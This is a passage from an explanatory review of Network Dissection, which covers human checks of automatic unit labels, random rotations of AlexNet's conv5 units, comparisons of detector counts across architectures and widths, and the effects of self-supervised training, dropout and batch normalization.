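The team checked the automatic labels against human descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained on Places205. For each unit, three people had written a short phrase after looking at its top image patches. The team kept the most common phrase or, if all three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid. Only units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable and entered the comparison.

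For each interpretable unit, raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They voted yes or no on whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Some phrases were human descriptions and others were labels from the program. The phrases appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
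|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. The gap was much wider at conv1, where they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages leave out units that people could not describe. Counting all units, the program found a good label for about 138 of 256 in conv5 (54%) and about 21 of 96 in conv1.

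The results also depend on the type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units and 90% of the human ones. For the 21 scene units, they accepted 86% of the automatic labels and 81% of the human ones, a difference of one unit. The automatic labels did worst on textures, where raters accepted 39% of them and 96% of the human ones.

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units there. The ceiling on scores may also have contributed, because 36 of the 57 interpretable conv1 units respond to colours, and a common colour can easily lose to a smaller concept with a higher possible score. At conv4, people had described one unit as "horizontal lines", but the program, which has to choose from Broden's labels, called it "crosswalk".

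The raters saw only the images that activated a unit most, as in the 2014 study of object detectors. Some labels they rejected may therefore fit the unit's whole mask better than the votes suggest.

### Rotating the units

The 256 outputs of conv5 at one position in an image are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. The network could contain detectors for two reasons. Almost any direction in this space may correspond to some concept, in which case the axes do too, and single units are not special. Alternatively, such directions may be rare, and training may line them up with the axes.

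The first hypothesis was the usual assumption in 2017. Christian Szegedy and others had earlier found that random combinations of high-level units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. They judged this by inspecting images, whereas Network Dissection made it possible to count how many units or combinations matched a labelled concept.

Network Dissection replaced the units of conv5 with random mixtures of them. The researchers filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and used the Gram-Schmidt procedure to turn it into an orthogonal matrix Q. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old units, with weights from the corresponding row of Q. The rows are at right angles and have length 1, so Q rotates the space without stretching it.

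For example, suppose one unit responds to beds and another to lamps. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new unit is (bed + lamp) / √2, which responds to both objects. The second is (lamp − bed) / √2, which responds to lamps as long as there is no bed. The new pair contains the same information as the old one, but neither unit corresponds to a single object. With 256 units the mixing is more thorough, because each original unit typically has a weight of only about 1/16 in a new unit.

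Bau and colleagues found 80% fewer unique detectors after the rotation. Under the first hypothesis, the rotated units would have matched different concepts, but about as many. They also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the units unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation 10 times each on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number fell in both, and fell more in the Places network, which started with more detectors.

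The rotation removes no information. If f(x) is the output of conv5 and g is the rest of the network, the original network computes g(f(x)). A network that receives the rotated output Qf(x) can multiply it by the transpose of Q, which undoes the rotation, and then apply g to get the same answer as the original network for every image.

That argument assumes that someone adds the reverse rotation to the network. The team also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated units. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365 with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze everything up to pool5, and retrained the three fully connected layers from new random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original pool5 units and 51.7% with rotated ones. Both versions improved, so the gain comes from the extra training. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate even when one has many more detectors,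 which means accuracy doesn't measure how interpretable a network's units are.

### Single units and other directions

The rotation experiment is good evidence that the axes of AlexNet's conv5 differ from random directions. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether an IoU of 0.04 is enough to call a unit a detector, because the original and rotated units had to meet the same threshold. But a random mixture of 256 units is a weak baseline, and the experiment leaves open whether a carefully chosen mixture matches a concept better than any single unit does.

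In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested this with Broden, mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of the 682 concepts with pixel labels, they trained a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted sum marked the concept's pixels. They then compared the weighted sum with the best single unit on images not used for training. The weighted sums scored higher on average from conv1 onward, and up to four times as high for some colours. In conv5, the score peaked when the sum combined about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

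A mixture with many adjustable weights has an advantage over one unit, so some improvement is to be expected. It is still real information about the concept, present in other units, that a single-unit label misses. The two results are compatible. A unit may be much closer to "bed" than a random direction is, while several units together are closer still. (Fong and Vedaldi's scores are not comparable with Network Dissection's, because they computed IoU only on images that contain the concept and so did not penalise responses elsewhere.)

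The original experiment also did not explain why the axes are special. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the cause is ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero. ReLU acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers before ReLU has an exact equivalent after it, but a general rotation has no equivalent after it. ReLU therefore affects the unit axes differently from all other directions.

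They tested the idea by repeating the rotation on three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. They then trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU that normally follows the addition at the end of each block. It still reached 76.1% accuracy, but the share of interpretable units at the block outputs no longer fell with rotation. In ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that also lacks a ReLU at that point, the share rose. Even before rotation, these last two networks had far fewer units that matched a concept. A finding about AlexNet's units may therefore not apply to a layer without ReLU, even in an otherwise similar network. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, used a different method and also found that activation functions such as ReLU directly create these special axes.

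ReLU also explains why the retraining check worked. The team rotated the pool5 units after ReLU, just before a layer that computes weighted sums and can easily learn to reverse a rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the values before ReLU instead. They used a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. After each rotation, they froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy dropped considerably, and it dropped more for later layers. Rotating several layers in succession was about as bad as never having trained them. So the choice of axes matters to the computation, although this alone doesn't show that the axes correspond to human concepts.

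Researchers have since used gradual rotation for other questions. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) uses it to study how similar separately trained image networks are, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) applies it to language models.

Neither rotation nor IoU can show whether the network needs a unit to recognise the thing the unit is named after. A lamp detector might be active whenever there is a lamp yet have almost no influence on the network's answer. The 2023 critique counts a unit as representing a concept only if the unit is active for that concept and removing it damages the network's handling of the concept. Later experiments in which researchers switched units off address the second condition.

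### What the method misses

Zhou and colleagues list five potential biases. One is that units may respond to things that Broden doesn't contain, some of which are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. *Shape or Texture* adds that Broden has no concepts for shapes, so a unit that responds to round things in general cannot get an accurate label. Later labelling methods replaced the fixed list of concepts with free-form descriptions.

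Units can also be more specific than the labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which would have a low IoU with "chair" because most of a chair's pixels are not legs. Such a unit might be very selective and still not count as a detector. A third bias is that the method scores units one at a time, so it misses groups of units that represent a concept together. Fong and Vedaldi's results suggest that such groups are common.

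The fourth bias is that the enlarged map can be shifted by a few pixels relative to the object, because a unit's strongest response may come from an off-centre part of its receptive field. The shift hardly matters for a building, but it can remove much of the overlap for a unit that detects small objects. All four biases make the method more likely to miss an interpretable unit than to produce a false positive. False positives come mainly from the low IoU threshold and the large number of concepts tested.

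The fifth bias is that comparing networks by their number of unique detectors may favour large ones, because a layer with more units has more chances to match each of the 1,197 concepts. Dividing by the number of units doesn't fully correct for this, because the number of unique detectors can't keep growing in proportion once several units detect the same concept.

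## Five architectures compared: depth, width and layer

Network Dissection needs no new human labels, so Bau and colleagues at MIT could apply it to networks far too large for the Mechanical Turk labeling used in 2014. They compared AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and the journal version added DenseNet-161. For each architecture, they used one network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places365. They scored the last convolutional layer, where object and scene detectors are most common, and counted its unique detectors (the different concepts that at least one unit matches).

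Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, and on their project page Bau and colleagues also rank Places365 above the smaller Places205. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures "seem to have greater interpretability", and add that the networks also differ in the structure of their layers. Later in the paper, they write without qualification that interpretability increases with depth.

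The ranking by unique detectors can't support that claim by itself, because the five networks have the same order by depth as by width, and the ranking fits both equally well. The number of layers and the number of units at the last convolutional stage both rise at every step from AlexNet through VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet to DenseNet. The ranking departs from this order in two places, with VGG ahead of GoogLeNet and ResNet ahead of DenseNet.

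The team also divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, and VGG ranks first on that measure. Zhou and colleagues prefer the undivided count because it better reflects how many different concepts a layer covers.

### Counting detectors and counting concepts

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, gives exact numbers for object detectors in four of the networks. The slides list them under the headings "Object units built from Places" and "Object units built from ImageNet", and a histogram in Zhou and colleagues' workshop paper shows the same numbers for the same training sets. The percentages and the last column are calculated by division.

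| Network | Units | Object detectors | Different objects | Detectors, share of units | Different objects, share of units | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 32% | 16% | 2.0 |
| ResNet, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 38% | 4% | 9.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 19% | 8% | 2.3 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 42% | 4% | 11.4 |

Among the Places networks, ResNet has detectors for twice as many distinct objects as AlexNet, but only a quarter as many relative to layer size. The share of units that are object detectors is similar, at 38% in ResNet and 32% in AlexNet. Which network looks more interpretable therefore depends on whether the aim is to cover many concepts, limit repetition or understand a typical unit.

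The advantage of Places over ImageNet also depends on what is counted. Zhou and colleagues write in the workshop paper that, for the same architecture, more object detectors emerge in the network trained on scenes. For AlexNet, this is true of both the total number of detectors and the number of different objects they detect. For ResNet, it is true only of the number of different objects, and the ImageNet network has 84 more detectors in total. Many of the extra detectors are probably for dogs, the object with the most detectors in both ImageNet networks. In the Places networks, the object with the most detectors is water for AlexNet and airplanes for ResNet. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports up to 37 ResNet units for "airplane".

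The thirty-seven airplane units may not be redundant. Zhou and colleagues observe that detectors for the same object respond to different appearances of it, even within one network. One unit might respond to jets on a runway and another to small planes in the sky, but Broden has a single label for both. In that case, dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units penalises a network for having units that are more specific than the labels.

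In ResNet-152, objects with more detectors don't seem to have better ones. Zhou and colleagues compared the number of detectors for each object with the detectors' average IoU and found a correlation of 0.08. They describe this as weakly positive, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation, so in practice there is no relationship.

### How width inflates the number of unique detectors

A wider layer has more chances to match each concept, and a simple model shows how much this raises the count. Suppose that each unit in a layer has a probability p of becoming a detector for concept c, independently of the other units. In a layer of N units, the expected number of unique detectors is

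U(N) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_c)^N]

where the sum is over all concepts. If one unit in 100 detects cars, a layer of 256 units has a 92% chance of containing a car detector, and a layer of 2,048 units is practically certain to have one. For a concept that only one unit in 2,000 detects, the chance rises from about 12% to about 64%. The wider layer gains mostly from rare concepts, even though its units are no better.

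U(N) grows more slowly than N, so if two layers have equally good units, the wider one gets the lower ratio. ResNet's 4% is therefore not evidence that its units are worse than AlexNet's.

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large and a small sample. They solve it with rarefaction, which means calculating how many species a random part of the large sample would contain if it were the size of the small one. A random 256 of the 2,048 units in the Places ResNet would include about 97 object detectors. The number of different objects these detectors cover depends on how evenly the ResNet's detectors are divided among objects. If all 84 objects had the same number of detectors, the 256 units would cover about 59 objects, which is the maximum. If half of the objects had one detector each and the other half shared the rest equally, the 256 units would cover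 about 43. AlexNet covers 40, so ResNet's lead could be quite small at equal width.

For the ImageNet networks, the same two assumptions give about 59 and 40 objects, compared with 21 for AlexNet. ResNet's lead among these networks is so large that width alone is unlikely to explain it. These figures are estimates, and the team could get exact values by repeatedly drawing 256 units from its own results.

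Width can't explain two other comparisons in the full ranking. VGG has twice as many units as AlexNet and more unique detectors per unit, so it must have more than twice as many unique detectors. Doubling the width with equally good units would give less than twice as many. VGG also has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet, with half as many units. VGG is deeper than AlexNet but shallower than GoogLeNet, so the deeper network has more unique detectors only in the first comparison. The counts don't show whether depth gives ResNet an advantage over VGG, because ResNet has more unique detectors in total but fewer per unit, which four times the width could produce without any help from depth.

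### From lower to higher layers

Zhou and colleagues also compared layers within four networks trained on Places365, scoring all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and a selection from VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. In every network, the higher layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. In AlexNet, the detectors in conv1 and conv2 were mostly for colours and textures.

The human descriptions of units in an AlexNet trained on Places205, which the team used to check its method, show the same change. The table counts only units whose descriptions raters accepted as valid.

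| Units described as | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours or textures | 55 (57%) | 98 (38%) | 108 (28%) | 91 (24%) | 35 (14%) |
| Object parts | 0 | 0 | 13 (3%) | 17 (4%) | 16 (6%) |
| Objects | 2 (2%) | 22 (9%) | 109 (28%) | 127 (33%) | 114 (45%) |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 (2%) | 15 (4%) | 14 (4%) | 21 (8%) |

Conv4 has more object units than conv5 (127 against 114), but it is also 1.5 times as wide, and the share of object units rises from 33% in conv4 to 45% in conv5. The share is the better measure here because the counts include all object units, even those that detect the same object, and so grow in proportion to width. The two object units in conv1 are probably mistakes, since a patch of 11 × 11 pixels is too small to contain an object.

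Units in higher layers can detect more complex concepts because receptive fields grow with each layer. A unit in a high layer can respond to a whole car, while one in a low layer can respond only to an edge of it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that greater network depth encourages more complex concepts. "Depth" can mean a layer's position in a network or the total number of layers, and this result is about position. Finding more object detectors in conv5 than in conv2 doesn't show that the last layer of a 152-layer network has more than the last layer of a 16-layer one.

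### Where the last convolutional layer sits

The last convolutional layer plays different roles in these networks, which complicates comparing them at that layer. In AlexNet and VGG-16, two fully connected layers come between it and the class scores. GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages of their final maps. Their last convolutional units must therefore already separate the classes, whereas in AlexNet fc6 and fc7 do part of that work. This difference may make detectors for scenes and whole objects more likely in the newer networks, whatever their depth.

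DenseNet raises a further problem because its final 2,208 maps accumulate over many layers. The last block receives 1,056 of them from earlier in the network, and each of its 24 layers adds 48 more. Slides by Bau and colleagues show DenseNet units numbered as high as 1016, so the team must have scored a much wider output than the 48 maps of the last convolution. If it scored all 2,208, many of the units it counted belong to earlier layers.

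The last layer of GoogLeNet may not be the best place to look for units that match objects. On the project page, Bau and colleagues show the two units with the highest IoU for each of five objects, in three networks trained on Places365. All ten ResNet units come from the last block, and nine of the ten VGG units come from the last convolutional layer. Seven of the ten GoogLeNet units come from inception_4e, which is two modules before the end and has 14 × 14 activation maps instead of 7 × 7. The table gives the better of the two scores.

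| Network | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

GoogLeNet's best unit scores higher than VGG's for four of the five objects, though GoogLeNet ranks below VGG by unique detectors. Five objects chosen as illustrations aren't enough to reverse that ranking, and a network with more units has more chances of a high score. Still, these results suggest that scoring only the last layer puts GoogLeNet at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would use each network's best layer, or layers at matching fractions of the total depth.

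A unit that scores high for one concept can also respond to other things. GoogLeNet's unit 759 is one of the network's two best for airplanes, with an IoU of 0.144, but Zhou and colleagues note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Another unit in the same layer responds to both horses and dogs.

### Widening AlexNet

The team tested the effect of width directly by building wider versions of AlexNet. In the simplest one, AlexNet-GAP-Wide, they increased conv5 from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling (GAP), which averages each of the 768 maps. The averages connect directly to the 365 scene classes. In AlexNet-GAP-WideAll, they also tripled the number of units in conv2, conv3 and conv4.

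After training on Places365, both networks were about as accurate as the standard AlexNet, the first about 0.5% below it and the second about 0.5% above. Both had many more unique detectors in conv5, and AlexNet-GAP-WideAll also had more in its other widened layers. The total number of detectors in conv5 also rose in AlexNet-GAP-Wide. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

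The experiment is the best evidence that width alone can change the detector count, but it also changed the classifier. With 365 output classes, the standard AlexNet has about 56 million weights above conv5, and AlexNet-GAP-Wide has about 280,000. Fully connected layers can build a concept from many conv5 units that mean little separately. AlexNet-GAP-Wide uses a single weighted sum instead, so each unit has to be useful by itself, which may encourage more detectors at any width. Testing an AlexNet with average pooling and the original 256 units would separate the effects of the two changes, but the published comparison uses the standard network as its baseline.

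Bau and colleagues suggest two reasons for the plateau above 768 units: AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or classifying scenes may not require more. Broden's limited set of labels could be a third reason. Once a layer has detectors for most of the common labeled concepts, additional units can only duplicate those detectors or respond to something without a label. If a deeper network with the same number of units had many more unique detectors, neither the scene task nor Broden could explain AlexNet's plateau.

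The team had two networks that it could have compared while holding width and classifier type constant. The widest AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer, and both average their feature maps before the classifier. The papers don't report the result of this comparison.

*Frivolous Units* (2019) found that extra units also contribute less and less in other networks. It varied the width of a ResNet-18 from a quarter of its normal size to four times that size, and classed a unit as frivolous if the network can do without it or if its output is nearly a combination of other units' outputs. As the network widened, the number of frivolous units rose faster than the number of other units. The same happened in Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and with other datasets and starting weights. This fits the plateau in AlexNet, though a unit can be dispensable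 and still match a concept.

### What else changes along with depth

The five networks differ in more than width and type of classifier. Some of these other differences probably put the deeper networks at a disadvantage, which makes ResNet's first place more impressive than it looks.

One is the resolution of the activation maps. At the last layer, GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet all have 7 × 7 maps, in which each value covers about 2% of the image, compared with 0.6% in AlexNet's 13 × 13 map. If a lamp covers 0.5% of a photograph and a unit marks exactly one grid square around it, the highest possible IoU is about 0.25 with the 7 × 7 map and 0.84 with the 13 × 13 map. Both are well above the threshold of 0.04, so a coarse map rarely rules out a detector by itself, but it leaves less room for other errors.

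Batch normalization is another factor, because adding it to AlexNet reduced the number of detectors. Of the five architectures, only ResNet and DenseNet use it.

The effect of ResNet's shortcuts is harder to predict. When Godfrey and colleagues rotated the units of a ResNet-50, the share of units matching a concept fell at the block outputs, where the shortcuts rejoin the network, but unexpectedly tended to rise inside the blocks. Those inner units are no easier to interpret than mixtures of them, so a count of interpretable units for "ResNet" may hold only for the block outputs. Apart from DenseNet, the other architectures have no shortcuts, so this distinction doesn't apply to them.

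Deeper networks are usually more accurate too, and accuracy itself may be associated with more detectors. To examine this, Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional outputs of many networks and tested them on other image collections. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better, but much of this pattern comes from a gap between networks trained with and without labels. In the conference version, the ImageNet ResNet was the best at recognising human actions, although it has fewer unique object detectors than the Places ResNet.

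### Whether Broden favours Places networks

The lead of Places over ImageNet could partly come from the probe dataset, Broden. All of Broden's scene concepts come from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes that Zhou and others at MIT created. Many of its outlined objects also come from ADE20K, whose photographs of rooms and streets are much like those in Places. But a unit in an ImageNet network that separates terriers from spaniels can get no more specific label than "dog". Broden's labels therefore probably cover more of what a Places network learns than of what an ImageNet network learns.

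Broden probably doesn't explain all of the Places networks' lead. They also lead when each object is counted only once, by 40 to 21 for AlexNet and by 84 to 75 for ResNet. In the 2014 study, where people labeled units in their own words, the Places AlexNet had more than twice as many object units as the ImageNet one. Scoring the same units separately on Broden's ADE20K images and on its Pascal images, which show more animals and vehicles, would test this directly. If the Places networks' lead disappeared on the Pascal images, the choice of probe images would account for most of it.

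There is also some doubt about how the Places ResNet was trained. Zhou and colleagues state in the journal version that they trained all the supervised networks from scratch, but the 2016 paper on Places describes its ResNet as an ImageNet network trained further on scenes. If the team dissected that network, some of its 84 objects may come from ImageNet. That could partly explain why the Places ResNet leads the ImageNet ResNet by only 12%, while the Places AlexNet leads the ImageNet AlexNet by 90%.

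### Changing only the number of layers

The ResNet family allows a controlled test of depth. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share the same block type, widths, normalization and classifier, and each ends in 2,048 maps of 7 × 7. They differ only in the number of blocks, mainly in the third of their four stages, which has 6, 23 and 36 blocks respectively. An experimenter could train each network several times on the same images and count the unique detectors in the last layer. If depth matters, the count should rise from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 by more than it varies between repeated runs. The VGG family, with 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers, would allow the same test without shortcuts or batch normalization.

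No such comparison seems to have appeared. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) came closest for width. Its nine networks included ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which has the same number of layers but twice as many units inside each block. People who tried to predict which images activate a unit did about equally well for both. The study also used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 to examine depth, but those networks differ in as many other ways as the five in the MIT comparison.

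*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), a much larger survey, found that a layer's position in the network and its width do influence how interpretable its units are. The survey replaced human participants with a program that judges how similar images look, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Almost all of the networks came from timm, a public model library that includes ResNets of several depths, so data of this kind could show the effect of adding layers to an otherwise unchanged design.

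One result suggests that even a shallow network can cover many of Broden's concepts. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applied Network Dissection to 512 learned directions, each a weighted mixture of units, in a ResNet-18. Of these, 407 counted as detectors, together matching 269 different concepts: 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures, 11 parts, 4 materials and 1 colour. According to the 2023 critique, the original ResNet's 2,048 single units covered about a quarter of Broden, or roughly 300 concepts. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the newer study used only part of the labelled images for scoring and chose its directions by training. Still, the 18-layer network matched nearly as many concepts with a quarter as many directions, so a low count for single units in a shallow network doesn't mean that the network lacks the concepts.

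## One architecture under different training tasks and settings

The five architectures in the MIT comparison differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training on units. To study that effect, Bau and colleagues kept AlexNet's design and varied the task, settings and duration of its training. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues also switched a trained network from one image collection to the other. In each case, they used Network Dissection to count the detectors in conv5.

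### Learning without labels

Labelling a million photographs by hand is slow, so in the mid-2010s several research groups looked for training tasks whose correct answers come from the images themselves, an approach called self-supervised learning. For example, a program can turn a colour photograph grey and train a network to restore the colours.

Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve networks trained on such tasks. In the puzzle task, the network works out the arrangement of an image's shuffled tiles. In the context task, it predicts where one patch lies relative to another. The tracking network learns to produce similar outputs for the same moving patch in different frames of a video, and the audio network predicts the ambient sound from a single frame. Other tasks include filling in a missing part of an image, putting video frames in order and estimating how the camera moved.

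Eleven of the networks use AlexNet or a close variant. The exception, transinv, which learned from patterns that persist across videos, uses VGG, so its differences from the others may come from the architecture.

None of the twelve networks had as many unique detectors as the AlexNet trained on Places365. They had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and texture detectors were especially dominant in the colorization and tracking networks. The audio network had some object and part detectors, perhaps because recognising things that make sounds, such as people and cars, helps with its task. A few part detectors also appeared in the puzzle network, which has to align the parts of objects.

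The team concludes that units represent the concepts a network's task requires, and gives as an example the colorization network, which has almost no colour detectors. But that network's task is to produce colour, so by the same argument it should have colour detectors. A simpler explanation is that its input is grey. A unit could still learn to respond to things that are usually green, such as grass, but even a perfect detector of an average colour only just passes the threshold, so a unit relying on such indirect cues would rarely pass. Even the Places AlexNet, which receives colour images, has only one colour detector in conv5.

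These networks also differ in their training images. The colorization network was trained on ImageNet photographs and the tracking network on videos, so a difference between their results could come from the images as well as the task. Comparing the colorization network with the ordinary ImageNet AlexNet isolates the effect of the task better, because both were trained on the same photographs, although the colorization network received them in grey.

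Object detectors can emerge without class labels, however. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch as part of a system that writes captions, using COCO photographs with five human-written captions each. Many object detectors emerged in the network's last convolutional layer. The captions apparently provided enough information for this, even though they name objects without saying where they are.

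### Newer self-supervised networks

The training tasks of the mid-2010s are no longer used, and little can be inferred from results on them about current self-supervised networks. In contrastive learning, a newer approach, a program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently. The network learns to give the two versions similar outputs that differ from its outputs for other photographs.

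In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) applied Network Dissection to ResNet-50s trained this way on ImageNet, with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the images. Where labels were available, the networks also learned to give similar outputs for photographs of the same class. The network trained without labels had more detectors than an ordinary supervised ResNet-50, the reverse of the 2017 result for AlexNet. The number of detectors rose further with the share of labeled images. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the images labeled.

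The shortage of detectors in the older networks therefore wasn't an inevitable result of learning without labels. The new comparison has a weakness too, because the contrastive networks trained for 800 passes through the images, while a supervised ResNet-50 usually trains for about 90. A higher total also doesn't necessarily mean more object detectors, the kind the older networks lacked.

The best evidence on more recent methods comes from *From Colors to Classes*, in which Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared four vision transformers. Each has 12 blocks, and the team labelled the 768 output units of each block with CLIP-Dissect. This method takes the images that activate a unit most and uses a model trained on pictures and text to find the best-matching word from a list of 20,000. The probe dataset combined Broden with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

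| Network | Training task | Labels of its units |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Predict the classes of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet | Tends to have the most different concepts; many plants and animals in late layers |
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different views of an image, without labels | Many plants and animals in late layers; steep rise in objects in the last layer |
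| CLIP | Match images with their captions | About a quarter of labelled units in late layers are for activities |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden parts of an image | Fewest different concepts; almost half of labelled units in middle layers are for textures and materials |

In all four networks, colours are the largest group in the first layer, and objects, plants and animals become common in late layers. The number of different concepts roughly doubles from the early layers, which have fewer than 100, to the late ones. DINOv2 has units for objects and animals even though it learned without labels. MAE's task resembles the older one of filling in missing parts, and its units tend to respond to textures, much as those of the older networks did. CLIP has units for activities, probably because captions often mention what people are doing.

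These results can't show which network has the most interpretable units. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units that matched their label better than the average for their layer, so all four networks had 309 to 331 labelled units per layer on average. The average match was 0.21 for DINOv2 and 0.17 for the other three, and with one fixed threshold DINOv2 would have had more concepts. The networks also learned from different images, so they differ in more than their training task.

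A smaller comparison also suggests that labels help but aren't necessary. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang recorded only whether each value in a network's internal representation was positive or negative. For each of 12 broad ImageNet categories, they selected the values whose signs best separated that category from the others, then combined their signs by vote. This method detected 9 categories in DINOv2 and 11 in a supervised vision transformer, with average detection scores of 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for the supervised network (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The supervised network had an advantage because it had learned from ImageNet labels. Each vote also combines many values, so these results don't count single-unit detectors.

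Some of what self-supervised networks learn has no everyday name. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies features built from many units, describes DINOv2 features for lines that converge towards a vanishing point and for the top faces of boxes. Broden has no label for either, so the older self-supervised networks may have had similar units that Network Dissection missed. But missing labels are unlikely to be the full explanation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also find DINOv2's and CLIP's features harder to interpret than those of a supervised transformer of the same size.

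### Dropout

In its other experiments, the team changed the settings of an AlexNet that was trained on Places205 and has an accuracy of 50.0%. Retraining it three times from new random weights gave similar detector counts, so a large change in the count probably comes from the setting rather than chance.

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. AlexNet uses it in fc6 and fc7. When the network was trained without it, accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2%, and conv5 had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

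The change in conv5 is surprising because dropout acts only on the layers above it. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps without dropout, fc6 and fc7 units can work together to detect objects by combining many texture units in conv5. With dropout, any of those fc6 and fc7 units may be missing, so it helps if conv5 units already detect whole objects. This is a guess, and the published result rests on a single network without dropout.

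### Batch normalization and the rotation hypothesis

Adding batch normalization to every convolutional layer raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. For each unit, batch normalization computes

y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where x is the unit's value before normalization, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its values over the current batch of images, and γ and β are two numbers that the network learns for that unit.

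Bau, Zhou and their colleagues suspect that normalization has an effect similar to the random rotation in their earlier experiment. They reason that it "whitens" the units, so that none stands out by its scale, and training can then rotate the axes more easily. A concept that would otherwise have had its own unit might end up spread over several.

The formula shows that batch normalization rescales each unit separately, without mixing units. Full whitening would mix them, because it also removes correlations between units. ReLU, which probably makes the unit axes special, still acts on each unit separately. If the hypothesis is right, the rotation must therefore happen gradually during training, despite ReLU.

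ResNet and DenseNet are evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that batch normalization always acts like a random rotation. If it did, ResNet should have far fewer detectors. Both networks use batch normalization, yet they have the most unique detectors of the five architectures. The share of units that detect objects is also slightly higher in the Places ResNet than in the Places AlexNet without batch normalization.

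Batch normalization might still lower the detector count in every network, if ResNet's greater width, its depth or its simpler classifier outweighs this loss. VGG, which has no batch normalization, does have the most unique detectors per unit, but that measure favours narrower layers.

Godfrey and colleagues' rotations of a ResNet-50 are more informative because they test the axes directly. The axes were still special at the block outputs, despite the batch normalization inside each block. They were not special inside the blocks, which is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. The difference could arise because a block's output is the sum of normalized values and the shortcut's values, whereas the units inside a block come straight from normalization and ReLU.

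The most direct test would be to rotate conv5 in the AlexNet with batch normalization. If training has already mixed its units, rotation should remove few detectors. If rotation removes a large share of the remaining detectors, the axes are still special and the loss of detectors needs another explanation. The two versions of VGG-16, with and without batch normalization, would allow a second test.

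### When detectors appear during training

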